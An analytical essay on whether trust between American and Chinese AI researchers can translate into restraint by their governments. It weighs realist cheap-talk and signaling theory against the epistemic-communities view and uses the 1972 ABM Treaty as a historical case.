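# Limits on turning trust among scientists into restraint by rival governments

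## How a scientist's trust could reach a government's decision

Scientists who work on a dangerous technology sometimes know and trust their counterparts in a rival country even as the two governments prepare for conflict. Attempts to use that trust go back at least to 1955, when Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn the world together about nuclear weapons. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares that appeal to a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western researchers on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are now in a similar position over AI, with researchers who talk to each other while their governments compete.

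*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The paper describes cooperation between the two governments as "much more limited". Their presidents first discussed AI at one of their meetings in 2023.

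Joint papers are weak evidence of trust, since people may write together only because each needs the other's skills. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are better evidence. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started these meetings in 2023 with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, 2026) reports that participants at the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, spent three days drafting and signing a joint statement. They warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and they asked governments to work together to prevent this. By then, the Chinese and US governments had gone about two years without an official conversation on AI. Xiao (2026),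 writing from a Tsinghua research center in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the main obstacles "less technical than political".

Restraint here means a government's decision not to build, test, deploy or use something it could, or to accept limits on it. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A statement of good intentions does not count as restraint. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared that they shared the aim of guiding AI toward its benefits, but they undertook no joint effort to act on it and gave nothing up.

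### What there is to trust

An American researcher may trust a Chinese colleague's honesty, her knowledge or her government, and these kinds of trust are easily confused. Trusting her honesty means expecting her to mean what she says and not to hide results. Trusting her knowledge means believing that she is competent and well enough placed to know the facts. Trusting her government means expecting that Beijing would not take advantage if Washington held back. A good reason for one kind of trust may be no reason for another. For example, the colleague may be honest but uninformed because her superiors withheld information, or she may know the facts and have orders to mislead.

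*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) mentions that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks from AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that the lab's results were similar to what his company had found. When two teams look for the same dangers and get similar answers, each has reason to trust the other's competence. Each also has some reason to trust the other's candor, because a team that wanted to hide a danger would probably have reported something else. But the similar results do not show either team whether the other's government would hold back a model that failed the tests. Restraint depends a great deal on trusting a rival government to do so. Creating that trust is called reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit its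 restraint. Scientists have much less evidence for judging a government's intentions than for judging each other's work.

### Who would carry the message

A scientist who has come to trust a foreign colleague still has to tell someone at home. The messenger is the person or body that brings an assessment of the rival to its own government. In AI, the likely messengers work for frontier labs or government AI evaluators. A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A government AI evaluator is a state body, or a body the state relies on, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The American evaluator is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their makers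 and also assesses Chinese ones. (Its official page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits a September 2026 order from President Trump that told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", which *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes.) CAISI acted as a messenger in 2026 when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organization inside Britain's science and technology ministry, tests leading models before and after release and informs British and allied governments about their risks. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises its government. *How Some of China's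 Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

### Five steps from trust to restraint

Suppose that a researcher at a Chinese lab tells an American friend that the lab has shelved a model because it was too good at breaking into computer networks, and that officials in Beijing want other Chinese labs to do likewise. For that conversation to produce restraint in Washington, five things have to hold:

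1. The scientists have learned something true about each other.
2. What they learned tells them something about the rival state's intentions.
3. They reach a decision-maker.
4. The decision-maker believes them.
5. The government acts, and keeps to what it has decided.

Because all five steps must hold, the chance that the whole chain holds is found by multiplying their individual chances. With invented numbers, if each step held four times out of five once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one of those steps held only one time in ten, the figure would fall to about 4 percent. More meetings between scientists improve the odds at step one but may not help at the step where the message is stuck.

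Learning something true takes contact, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track I means talks between officials, such as the dialogue on "super intelligence" that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Track 1.5 mixes private experts with officials who attend in a private capacity. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) describes an event with roughly that mix, a closed-door evening that CnAISDA organized in Shanghai in July 2026, where science officials from foreign embassies joined academics and company staff. Track II means talks between private persons only, such as the four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 described in *China–Europe Track II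 Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026). Because Track II participants are not speaking for a state, they can speak more freely, but nothing they say there commits a state.

Scientists who keep meeting may grow into an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and policy aims on one problem. The IDAIS signatories come close to this, since they agree on what the danger is and what governments should do about it. Shared standards of proof matter because they let experts test each other's claims rather than take them on faith. Yao similarly argued in Shanghai that reproducible evaluations and shared standards build trust.

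Even so, the first step can fail for ordinary reasons. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to take part without worrying that later travel or exchanges will become harder. Even honest researchers who do meet may have to withhold information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves information that bears on national security, and Singer wants both sides to keep some of their testing methods secret.

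The Chinese researcher in the example may also be right about her own lab but only guessing about the Chinese government. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics often work with foreigners for reasons unrelated to their governments' plans. In those cases, the collaboration is no evidence about the plans. Singer and colleagues judge that CnAISDA's experts appear to be sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backs the association mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. An American who rightly trusted those experts could therefore still misjudge the government.

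Even when a scientist correctly reports that a rival government is only defending itself, the report may not give officials much reason to relax. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. For example, an AI model that helps engineers find and repair weak points in their own country's banking software can also find weak points in a rival's banks. Xiao describes several measures of this general kind. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Each side could present its own measure as protection, and Xiao fears a cycle of escalation.

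An expert also needs access, meaning a regular way to put a view before someone who can make the decision or who advises that person. Jade Leung has it in Britain, as both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan, a CnAISDA expert, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met President Xi Jinping after the company's success in early 2025, but one meeting does not give a person a regular way to pass on bad news or second thoughts. Most people who know the technology well have no such access. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap", in which much of the knowledge is in companies and universities while the power to make policy is in government.

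Officials who listen to a scientist from their own country may still not trust what the scientist says about a foreign colleague. They have to ask whether the scientist is honest and competent, and also whether the colleague might have fooled an honest and competent scientist. Singer wants Washington to draw on the expertise of frontier labs while staying aware that companies have interests of their own, and an official might reasonably wonder whether a lab that reports goodwill in China also hopes to sell there. Officials may also be quickest to suspect the judgment of people with the closest foreign friendships, who presumably know the most about the rival.

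Even when an official is convinced, a government can adopt an idea and its vocabulary without limiting anything. Unofficial ideas do enter official policy, a process called transfer, and CnAISDA is a partial example. Chinese experts with foreign connections saw Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes and then built a Chinese counterpart, with what its leaders credibly describe as government support. But it did not adopt the independent government testing that was central to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that the association's international work had not yet led to substantive safety policies at home, and that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth.

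Keeping to a decision is harder than announcing one. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned further rounds, but none had taken place by early September 2026. A limit on something a government badly wants to build would come under much heavier pressure than a plan to talk, either from the next administration or from the next breakthrough abroad. For both sides to show restraint, every step from a scientist's trust to a lasting government decision has to succeed in both countries, because a government that holds back alone will soon question how long it can continue.

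Disagreements about whether scientists' trust matters are mostly about which of these steps is the weak one. Realists, who see world politics as a contest between states that cannot be sure of one another's intentions, regard scientists' goodwill as cheap talk, a message that a dishonest sender can send as easily as an honest one. They conclude that a prudent government should give it little weight. Those who stress expert influence reply that governments are often unsure what their own interests require on technical questions, and that experts with access to officials can change what those officials want. A third view holds that trust matters only when it leads to costly signals, which are acts that a state planning to cheat would find too expensive or too risky to copy, and that the rival can check for itself.

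## The realist objection that goodwill is cheap talk

A realist adviser could accept that scientists from rival states sincerely trust each other and still tell a minister to change nothing. Even if everyone at an IDAIS meeting is honest and goes home convinced that the other side's government wants to avoid a catastrophe, a government that planned to take advantage of the minister's restraint would be glad to have its scientists leave the same impression.

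### Why a rival's intentions stay uncertain

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) derives the realist view that there is "little room for trust among states" from five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some power to hurt others, and no state can be certain what another intends. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. These assumptions don't make any state hostile, but together they give even a state that only wants to be safe a reason to suspect the rest, because a state that guesses wrong has nobody to call for help and may not survive.

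The assumption about intentions matters most for scientists. Mearsheimer bases it on two claims, that nobody can read a government's intentions with complete certainty and that intentions can change quickly. Even if a scientist correctly tells Washington that today's leaders in Beijing want only to defend themselves, Washington still does not know what the next leaders will want, and a limit on AI might have to outlast both groups of leaders. Mearsheimer's example is German reunification. Britain and France had been West Germany's allies for almost 45 years, yet both immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany. If allies still had such fears after that long, a few years of scientific workshops are unlikely to remove them between rivals.

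He adds two obstacles that would remain even if intentions looked good. One is cheating, which is especially dangerous in military matters because weapons can shift the balance of power so fast that the cheater wins before the victim recovers. The other is relative gains: a state cares whether its rival gets more out of a deal than it does. If American and Chinese labs pooled their methods for stopping models from helping with cyberattacks, both countries would be safer. But a realist in Washington might refuse if the methods also let Chinese companies release powerful models sooner, however well the researchers got on.

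Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes restrain themselves. He cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War, which he explains as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied each side's worries about cheating. His article is about international institutions, and he does not discuss scientists. The closest he comes is his account of critical theory, whose proponents expect intellectuals to change how states behave by changing how people talk about world politics. He finds little historical support for the theory.

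The step from uncertainty to distrust is the weak part of Mearsheimer's argument. People lend money to strangers without being completely sure of their intentions. Mearsheimer could reply that lenders have courts and states do not. That is a good reason for a government to demand more confidence before it takes a risk, but not to demand certainty or ignore evidence that makes one intention more likely than another. The reply also doesn't explain why two governments that both want to avoid a fight cannot simply tell each other so.

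### Why a costless assurance changes nothing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) reasons that war harms both sides, so rational leaders should look for a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He thinks the lack of a world government does not explain why they miss it. He asks why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

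He answers with a simple game. State A can take as much as it likes of whatever is in dispute, and state B then either gives in or fights. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. Suppose B can make an announcement before A moves and loses nothing by making it. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, every B would sound determined, even one that would never fight. A knows this, so it takes what it would have taken without the announcement, and the risk of war stays the same.

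Fearon uses the July crisis of 1914 as an example. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a motive to bluff. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon thinks that the British foreign secretary may therefore have seen too late that Germany needed a stronger warning. This episode fits Fearon's game less well, because cheap talk fools nobody in the game, but the chancellor's pretense apparently fooled the British for several days.

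Fearon's states exaggerate their willingness to fight, but a government trying to reassure a rival is tempted to exaggerate its willingness to hold back. If friendly words could persuade Washington to slow down, Beijing would have a reason to use them whether or not it meant to slow down itself, and Washington would have the same reason to use them on Beijing. When a Chinese scientist tells an American friend that Beijing wants dangerous models shelved, a careful official in Washington will discount the message much as Jagow discounted the Russian one.

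Fearon also describes commitment problems, in which both sides may know the truth about each other and still fail to agree because one of them will later gain by breaking the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to AI and treats commitment problems as the larger danger in the period before one state builds an AI far more capable than people. An accurate report that a rival means well today would do little to reassure a state that expected the rival to build such an AI first and then be free to ignore any bargain.

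### What would make an assurance credible

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) argues that an announcement carries information when it is costly in a way that might deter a state that didn't mean it. Leaders can sink costs, which means paying up front, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands, by arranging matters so that their own public will punish them if they fail to follow through. In his game, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon finds it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the game does not seem to work in every real case.

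A joint statement by scientists, such as the one from London, is a weak signal by either standard. Neither government gave up anything for it, and neither president would face angry voters or party colleagues for acting against it.

Fearon's signals are mostly threats. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out the corresponding theory for reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out his model with numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In it, two states each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

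| Outcome | Value to a benign state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts benign and hostile states equally, but only a hostile state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate with it. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is benign. With these payoffs, if the states play only once, cooperating is worthwhile for a benign state only when its trust is at least 0.5.

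Kydd addresses low trust by adding an opening round with smaller stakes. Suppose trust is only 0.2 and the opening round is worth half as much as the main one. A benign state that cooperates in the opening round expects to lose 0.2 there, because the rival is probably hostile. But if the rival is also benign, the two recognize each other and cooperate in the main round. That possibility adds an expected 0.4, for a total of 0.2. If the state defects in the opening round, it expects 0.1 there and nothing in the main round, because the rival takes it for a hostile state.

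A hostile state, by contrast, does better by defecting at once, which it expects to bring 0.2. If it cooperates first in order to betray its rival later, it loses 0.3 on average and then gains 0.4, for a total of 0.1. So only benign states cooperate in the opening round, and a state that cooperates then reveals that it is benign.

If the stakes of the opening round are too high, a benign state does not dare to cooperate, and if they are too low, a hostile state also cooperates to set up a bigger betrayal. With these payoffs and a trust level of 0.2, the opening round must be worth between 0.4 and about 0.67 of the main round. At a trust level of 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. Talk is like an opening round with stakes of zero, because a hostile state gives up nothing by sounding friendly.

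Offensive realists, who hold like Mearsheimer that states must seek as much power as they can, call this the "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that real governments ever find stakes that are just right. Kydd replies that a suitable range of stakes exists however low trust is. Yoder and Haynes accept Kydd's logic and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. But they think the theory may still describe how people behave, since players in their laboratory cooperated less than the model predicts.

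Kydd's model therefore refutes the claim that rivals can never reassure each other, but it barely weakens the case against relying on scientists' goodwill. In the model, benign states earn trust by taking a risk that a hostile state would refuse, but scientists who vouch for their government do not make it take any risk.

### Why scientists are weak guarantors

Most of this also applies to an ambassador's assurances. But a scientist's assurances have further weaknesses. The most obvious is that scientists do not control the weapons or the data centers. A researcher at a Chinese lab may sincerely promise a colleague in California that the lab will not release a dangerous model, but officials in Beijing can overrule her or ask another lab to build the same thing.

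A scientist may also not know what her government is planning. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, an article from a Washington think tank that favors free markets, notes that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. A Soviet biologist outside the program could have sincerely told American friends that her country had given up such weapons. Her claim would have been false, and the friends who knew her best would have believed it most firmly.

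Governments also influence which scientists meet foreigners and what those scientists know. In official talks, they choose their delegates openly. R Street complains that Beijing sent foreign ministry staff without technical training to its AI discussions with the Biden administration. In unofficial meetings, a government can influence who attends through travel permits, funding and invitations. Without ordering anyone to lie, it can let researchers who already believe in cooperation go abroad and keep from them anything that might change their minds. The researchers will be sincere, but their hosts will learn very little from that about the government that let them travel.

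Reputation partly answers this objection. In a footnote, Fearon allows that his result changes when the same parties deal with each other often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to build reputations. Scientists who meet every year have reputations to protect, and one caught lying may lose collaborators for good. But the scientist bears that loss, and the government can replace a discredited scientist with another whom nobody has reason to doubt. Reputation would restrain the government only if foreigners held the government itself responsible for what its scientists told them.

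### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how far different kinds of evidence ought to move a government. Suppose Washington is deciding whether to hold back a class of AI models. If both countries hold back, Washington gains 4. If Washington holds back and Beijing exploits this, Washington loses 6. If Washington races, it gets 0 whatever Beijing does. Beijing is trustworthy if it would hold back too, and p is the probability Washington assigns to Beijing being trustworthy. The expected value of holding back is 4p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.6. Washington starts with p at 0.4, so holding back would lose it 2 on average.

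Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change the belief that a rival is trustworthy. If that belief starts at p, and a trustworthy rival would produce the evidence with probability a and an untrustworthy one with probability b, the new belief is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). For a given p, the size of the change depends on how much a and b differ. When Beijing gives an assurance that it would give whether or not it was trustworthy, a and b are equal and the belief stays at 0.4.

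A scientist's report is somewhat better evidence than that. Suppose an American scientist who visits Chinese labs would return with a favorable view 90 percent of the time if Beijing is trustworthy and 70 percent if it is not, since an untrustworthy government can also be a good host. One favorable report then raises the belief that Beijing is trustworthy from 0.40 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.42), or about 0.46.

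| Evidence | Probability if Beijing is trustworthy | Probability if it is not | Washington's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assurance that either kind of government would give | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| One favorable report by a scientist | 90% | 70% | 0.46 |
| Four independent favorable reports | 66% | 24% | 0.65 |
| A costly act that untrustworthy states sometimes copy | 100% | 30% | 0.69 |

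Four favorable reports are enough to justify restraint if they are independent. Three fall just short, at 0.59. If one ministry arranged all four visits and briefed every host, the four scientists may all have seen the same performance. In the extreme case, their reports provide no more evidence than one, and Washington's estimate should stay at 0.46 however many scientists it sends through the same channel.

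A single costly act raises Washington's belief that its rival is trustworthy to 0.69, slightly more than the four reports do. That figure assumes that a trustworthy state would always perform the act. The Goldilocks problem would arise again if the act were so risky that trustworthy states performed it only 60 percent of the time. The belief would then rise only to 0.57, and Washington would keep racing.

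With the same numbers, an unfavorable report is more informative than a favorable one. It would lower Washington's belief that its rival is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.18, because only 10 percent of visits to a trustworthy rival lead to an unfavorable report. A government that listens to its scientists only when they are reassuring therefore ignores their more informative reports.

The size of the loss from being exploited matters as much as the evidence. If Washington stood to lose 3 instead of 6, its threshold for holding back would be about 0.43. It would still race at its starting belief of 0.4, but one favorable report would be enough to make it hold back. So even by realist reasoning, scientists' word could change a decision about a small limit that would do little damage if the rival cheated. The realist objection is strongest where misplaced trust would be disastrous, and those are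 the cases in which people most want restraint.

### The objection in Washington and Beijing in 2026

R Street published its article in May 2026, the week before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. It welcomes talks on AI but opposes signing any agreement, citing two past treaties. In the first, five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships. Japan left the system in 1934 and built without limits, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union secretly broke the second treaty, the ban on biological weapons.

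The two failures bear on scientists' trust in different ways. An American who trusted Japanese assurances in 1922 might have been right at the time, since the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, which fits Mearsheimer's point that intentions change. The Soviet case is closer to Fearon's point, because the Soviet government hid what it was doing almost from the day it signed. But two cases are too few to show how often such agreements fail, and R Street does not compare them with the Cold War arms control agreements that even Mearsheimer accepts as cooperation.

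R Street expects AI to be harder still. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does not show what the model can do. The article even claims that no one could tell an AI program that kept to a treaty from one that broke it. If that is right, trust among scientists cannot lead to an agreement that anyone can verify. The article makes this strong claim in one sentence, without technical evidence, yet much of the disagreement about AI agreements depends on whether it is true.

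Shortly before Xi's September visit, Harding (2026) made a similar case in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Harding expected few major announcements and wanted Americans to judge the summit by whether China kept its earlier promises. On AI, he advised officials to doubt that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would do much to constrain China. He noted that China had been slow to buy the farm goods it agreed to buy in May. Slow soybean purchases are weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a dangerous AI model, but they are conduct, and Harding wants conduct to count for more than assurances. The agreement that September to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue does not meet his objection, because a government gives up very little by agreeing to talk.

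Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt what American officials say. Harding mentions a report that a sale of Boeing aircraft was falling apart because China feared depending on American support that Washington could later cut off. For Beijing, this is a commitment problem. On AI, Xiao describes Washington as saying it wants to discuss shared risks while it widens sanctions and export controls on Chinese technology. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, whom R Street identified in May as the leader of the American side in the proposed AI talks, floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a strong new Chinese model came out. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

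A suspicious official in Beijing could put these facts together and conclude that American talk of AI safety is a form of containment, a way to persuade Chinese labs to slow down while American labs keep their lead. Xiao does not go that far, and argues for the dialogue while also criticizing Beijing for not having set out a clear public agenda of its own. But an American scientist who warns Chinese colleagues about dangerous models has to reckon with the suspicion, because someone who only wanted China to fall behind would give the same warning as someone sincere. Harding urges Washington to reject any agreement that weakens its controls on advanced chips. Whatever the merits of that advice, following it would give Beijing another reason to doubt American talk of shared risk.

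### What talk can convey when interests partly align

Fearon's result about free announcements holds in a game where B wants A to take less, whatever the truth is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what happens when interests conflict less sharply. In their model, one party knows something and sends a free message, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that the sender will not reveal the exact truth but may reveal a range that contains it, and that messages can carry more information the closer the two parties' interests are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything when interests are identical, but the message carries no information when they are completely opposed.

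Suppose a Chinese scientist knows how dangerous a new kind of AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. American officials think every value equally likely and want their precautions to match the danger. Beijing wants those precautions set 0.1 higher than the danger, because caution also slows American labs, and the scientist says what suits Beijing. The officials cannot believe an exact figure from her, because she would inflate it.

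They can believe her if she says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. When she says "below", they set their precautions at 0.15, the middle of that range, and when she says "above", they set them at 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, Beijing would like precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two. If the danger is lower than 0.3, Beijing does better when she says "below", and if it is higher, when she says "above". So she tells the truth, although nothing forces her to and lying carries no penalty.

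She could credibly use up to seven grades of danger if the gap between what the two governments want were 0.01, but she could convey nothing if it were 0.25 or more. How much officials should listen to a rival's scientists therefore depends on the subject. Xiao thinks the most promising subject for the two governments is misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and others not acting for a state. Neither government wants such groups to have biological weapons, so the gap there is probably small. The gap is about as wide as it can be on which country should have the better military AI.

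Cheap talk can sometimes prevent an arms race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two players deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each almost always prefers that neither does, but wants to arm if it expects the other to. There is a small chance that a player will arm no matter what. Without communication, that small chance is enough to start a race, because each player worries that the other is committed to arming or will arm out of fear. If the players can talk first, and the chance of meeting a committed armer is small enough, there is an outcome in which they almost always avoid the race.

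American sceptics would dispute the condition about committed armers. In the worked example above, Washington put the chance that Beijing was untrustworthy at 60 percent, which is far from small. Different assumptions also produce different results. Yoder and Haynes mention a later model that includes only cheap talk, which its creators take as support for offensive realism.

Some talk may also be harder to fake than it seems. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a model in which states reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, because doing so while secretly making hostile plans is burdensome. Regular contact between scientists could make the deception harder, since a government would have to hide its plans from more people. The Soviet weapons program suggests that a determined government can still keep up the deception.

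Scientists can also give their own government information that does not depend on the rival's intentions. In the worked example, racing was worth 0 to Washington whatever Beijing did. Suppose American scientists convince Washington that a race is dangerous in itself, so that it loses 2 if both countries race. The confidence in Beijing that Washington needs before holding back then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and two independent favorable reports about Beijing would be enough.

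## The case that experts move governments once they gain access

Scholars who stress expert influence start from cases where a government is unsure what would serve its interests. They argue that scientists matter chiefly because they can change their own government's view of those interests. In the early 1960s, for example, it was far from obvious in Washington or Moscow whether a defense against nuclear missiles would make a country safer. Realists, by contrast, mostly assume that a government knows what it wants and only has to decide whether to believe its rival.

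### How experts can change what a government wants

The best-known statement of this view is Haas (1992), *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on epistemic communities. Haas argues that leaders who face a complex technical problem cannot easily see what causes what, so they cannot tell which policy would serve them, and they turn to recognized experts. The experts explain the problem, propose policies and identify points on which negotiators might agree. In doing so, they help the state work out what its interests are.

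Suppose American officials want to stay ahead of China in AI and assume this means releasing stronger models as soon as possible. Government evaluators then persuade them that one new model would help criminals break into American hospitals. The officials still want to stay ahead, but they now think an early release would hurt their own country. They may delay it whatever Beijing does.

In a later restatement, *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities*, Haas (2001) argued that experts' influence depends on whether they can persuade others, win a position in the institutions that matter and keep their influence over time. A scientist who convinces a minister but loses her own post after the next election meets only some of these conditions. Scholars later paid less attention to the epistemic communities approach. In *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later*, Cross attributes this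 partly to a mistaken belief that only scientists can form such communities.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. No leader had experienced a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations came from theories and models supplied by a group of American scientists and strategists. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study on protecting Americans from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defense, however large, could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave him access to the White House.

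Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution. The experts produced ideas, the American government chose some of them as its basis for negotiating, and those ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in a treaty. The experts did not have to agree on everything, and Adler's community was several factions with some common ground against shared rivals. According to his list, quoted in a set of reading notes on the article, *Adler* (2008), its members thought through bargaining positions, helped to write rules, researched ways to verify compliance and suggested conditions for withdrawing from agreements. They also passed arms control ideas to the Soviet Union.

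Contact with foreign scientists comes late in this account. The ideas were American, and Adler stresses that the American government had chosen them before they became the basis of an agreement. If he is right, scientists who want to influence a rival state may need to convince their own government too, because the rival has little reason to adopt joint limits that the scientists' own government would refuse.

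### Missile defense, 1964 to 1972

Einstein and Russell's 1955 appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 on. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the conferences as a rare channel between East and West. American and Soviet scientists soon began discussing missile defense through such contacts.

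In 1964, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would not work against a determined enemy and that building them would start a race between defense and offense. They proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who later took part in similar exchanges, describes this in *Arms Control Physics* (1989).

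The claim that the defenses would fail rested on physics. An attacker can release light decoys along with the warheads. Because space has no air to slow the lighter objects, the decoys fly the same way as the warheads, and a defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at everything.

To illustrate the claim about an arms race, suppose a country wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads could reach a rival, because it believes this threat prevents an attack. If the rival builds a defense that should stop half of them, the country can restore the threat by building 100 more. Both sides have then spent a great deal, and neither is safer. If the defense fails in a war, 200 warheads arrive instead of 100.

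The Soviet government did not accept this at first, even after three years of conversations between scientists. In June 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defenses, and Kosygin rejected the idea.

But the conversations had reached influential people in Moscow. According to von Hippel, they included Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and both helped change their government's position. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls that Jeremy Stone, later executive director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for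 a treaty.

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. This was restraint, because both governments gave up defenses they could have built.

In a 1983 letter to the FAS, a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had played key roles in persuading senior Soviet physicists that missile defenses were pointless and harmful. The letter writers wanted American help at the time, so they had a reason to be generous. But it would have been odd for Soviet scientists to make up a story that credited foreigners with a change of mind in Moscow.

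Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) draws on Russian archives and interviews with people from both countries, and includes a chapter on Brezhnev and the treaty. Evangelista concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial part in Soviet security policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, adds that such people got a hearing because they and their organizations were credible. Officials in both countries tended to dismiss them as amateurs.

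The realist objection is much weaker here than against a scientist's assurance about intentions. A suspicious Soviet official might have thought the Americans wanted to talk Moscow out of a defense it needed, but Artsimovich and Millionshchikov did not have to take the Americans' word about decoys, because Soviet physicists could do the calculations themselves. The prediction that the United States would answer a Soviet defense with more missiles did concern American behavior, but governments readily believe that a rival will act in its own interest. Trust between the scientists probably still helped, by making people more willing to consider a strange argument and to discuss a military subject at all.

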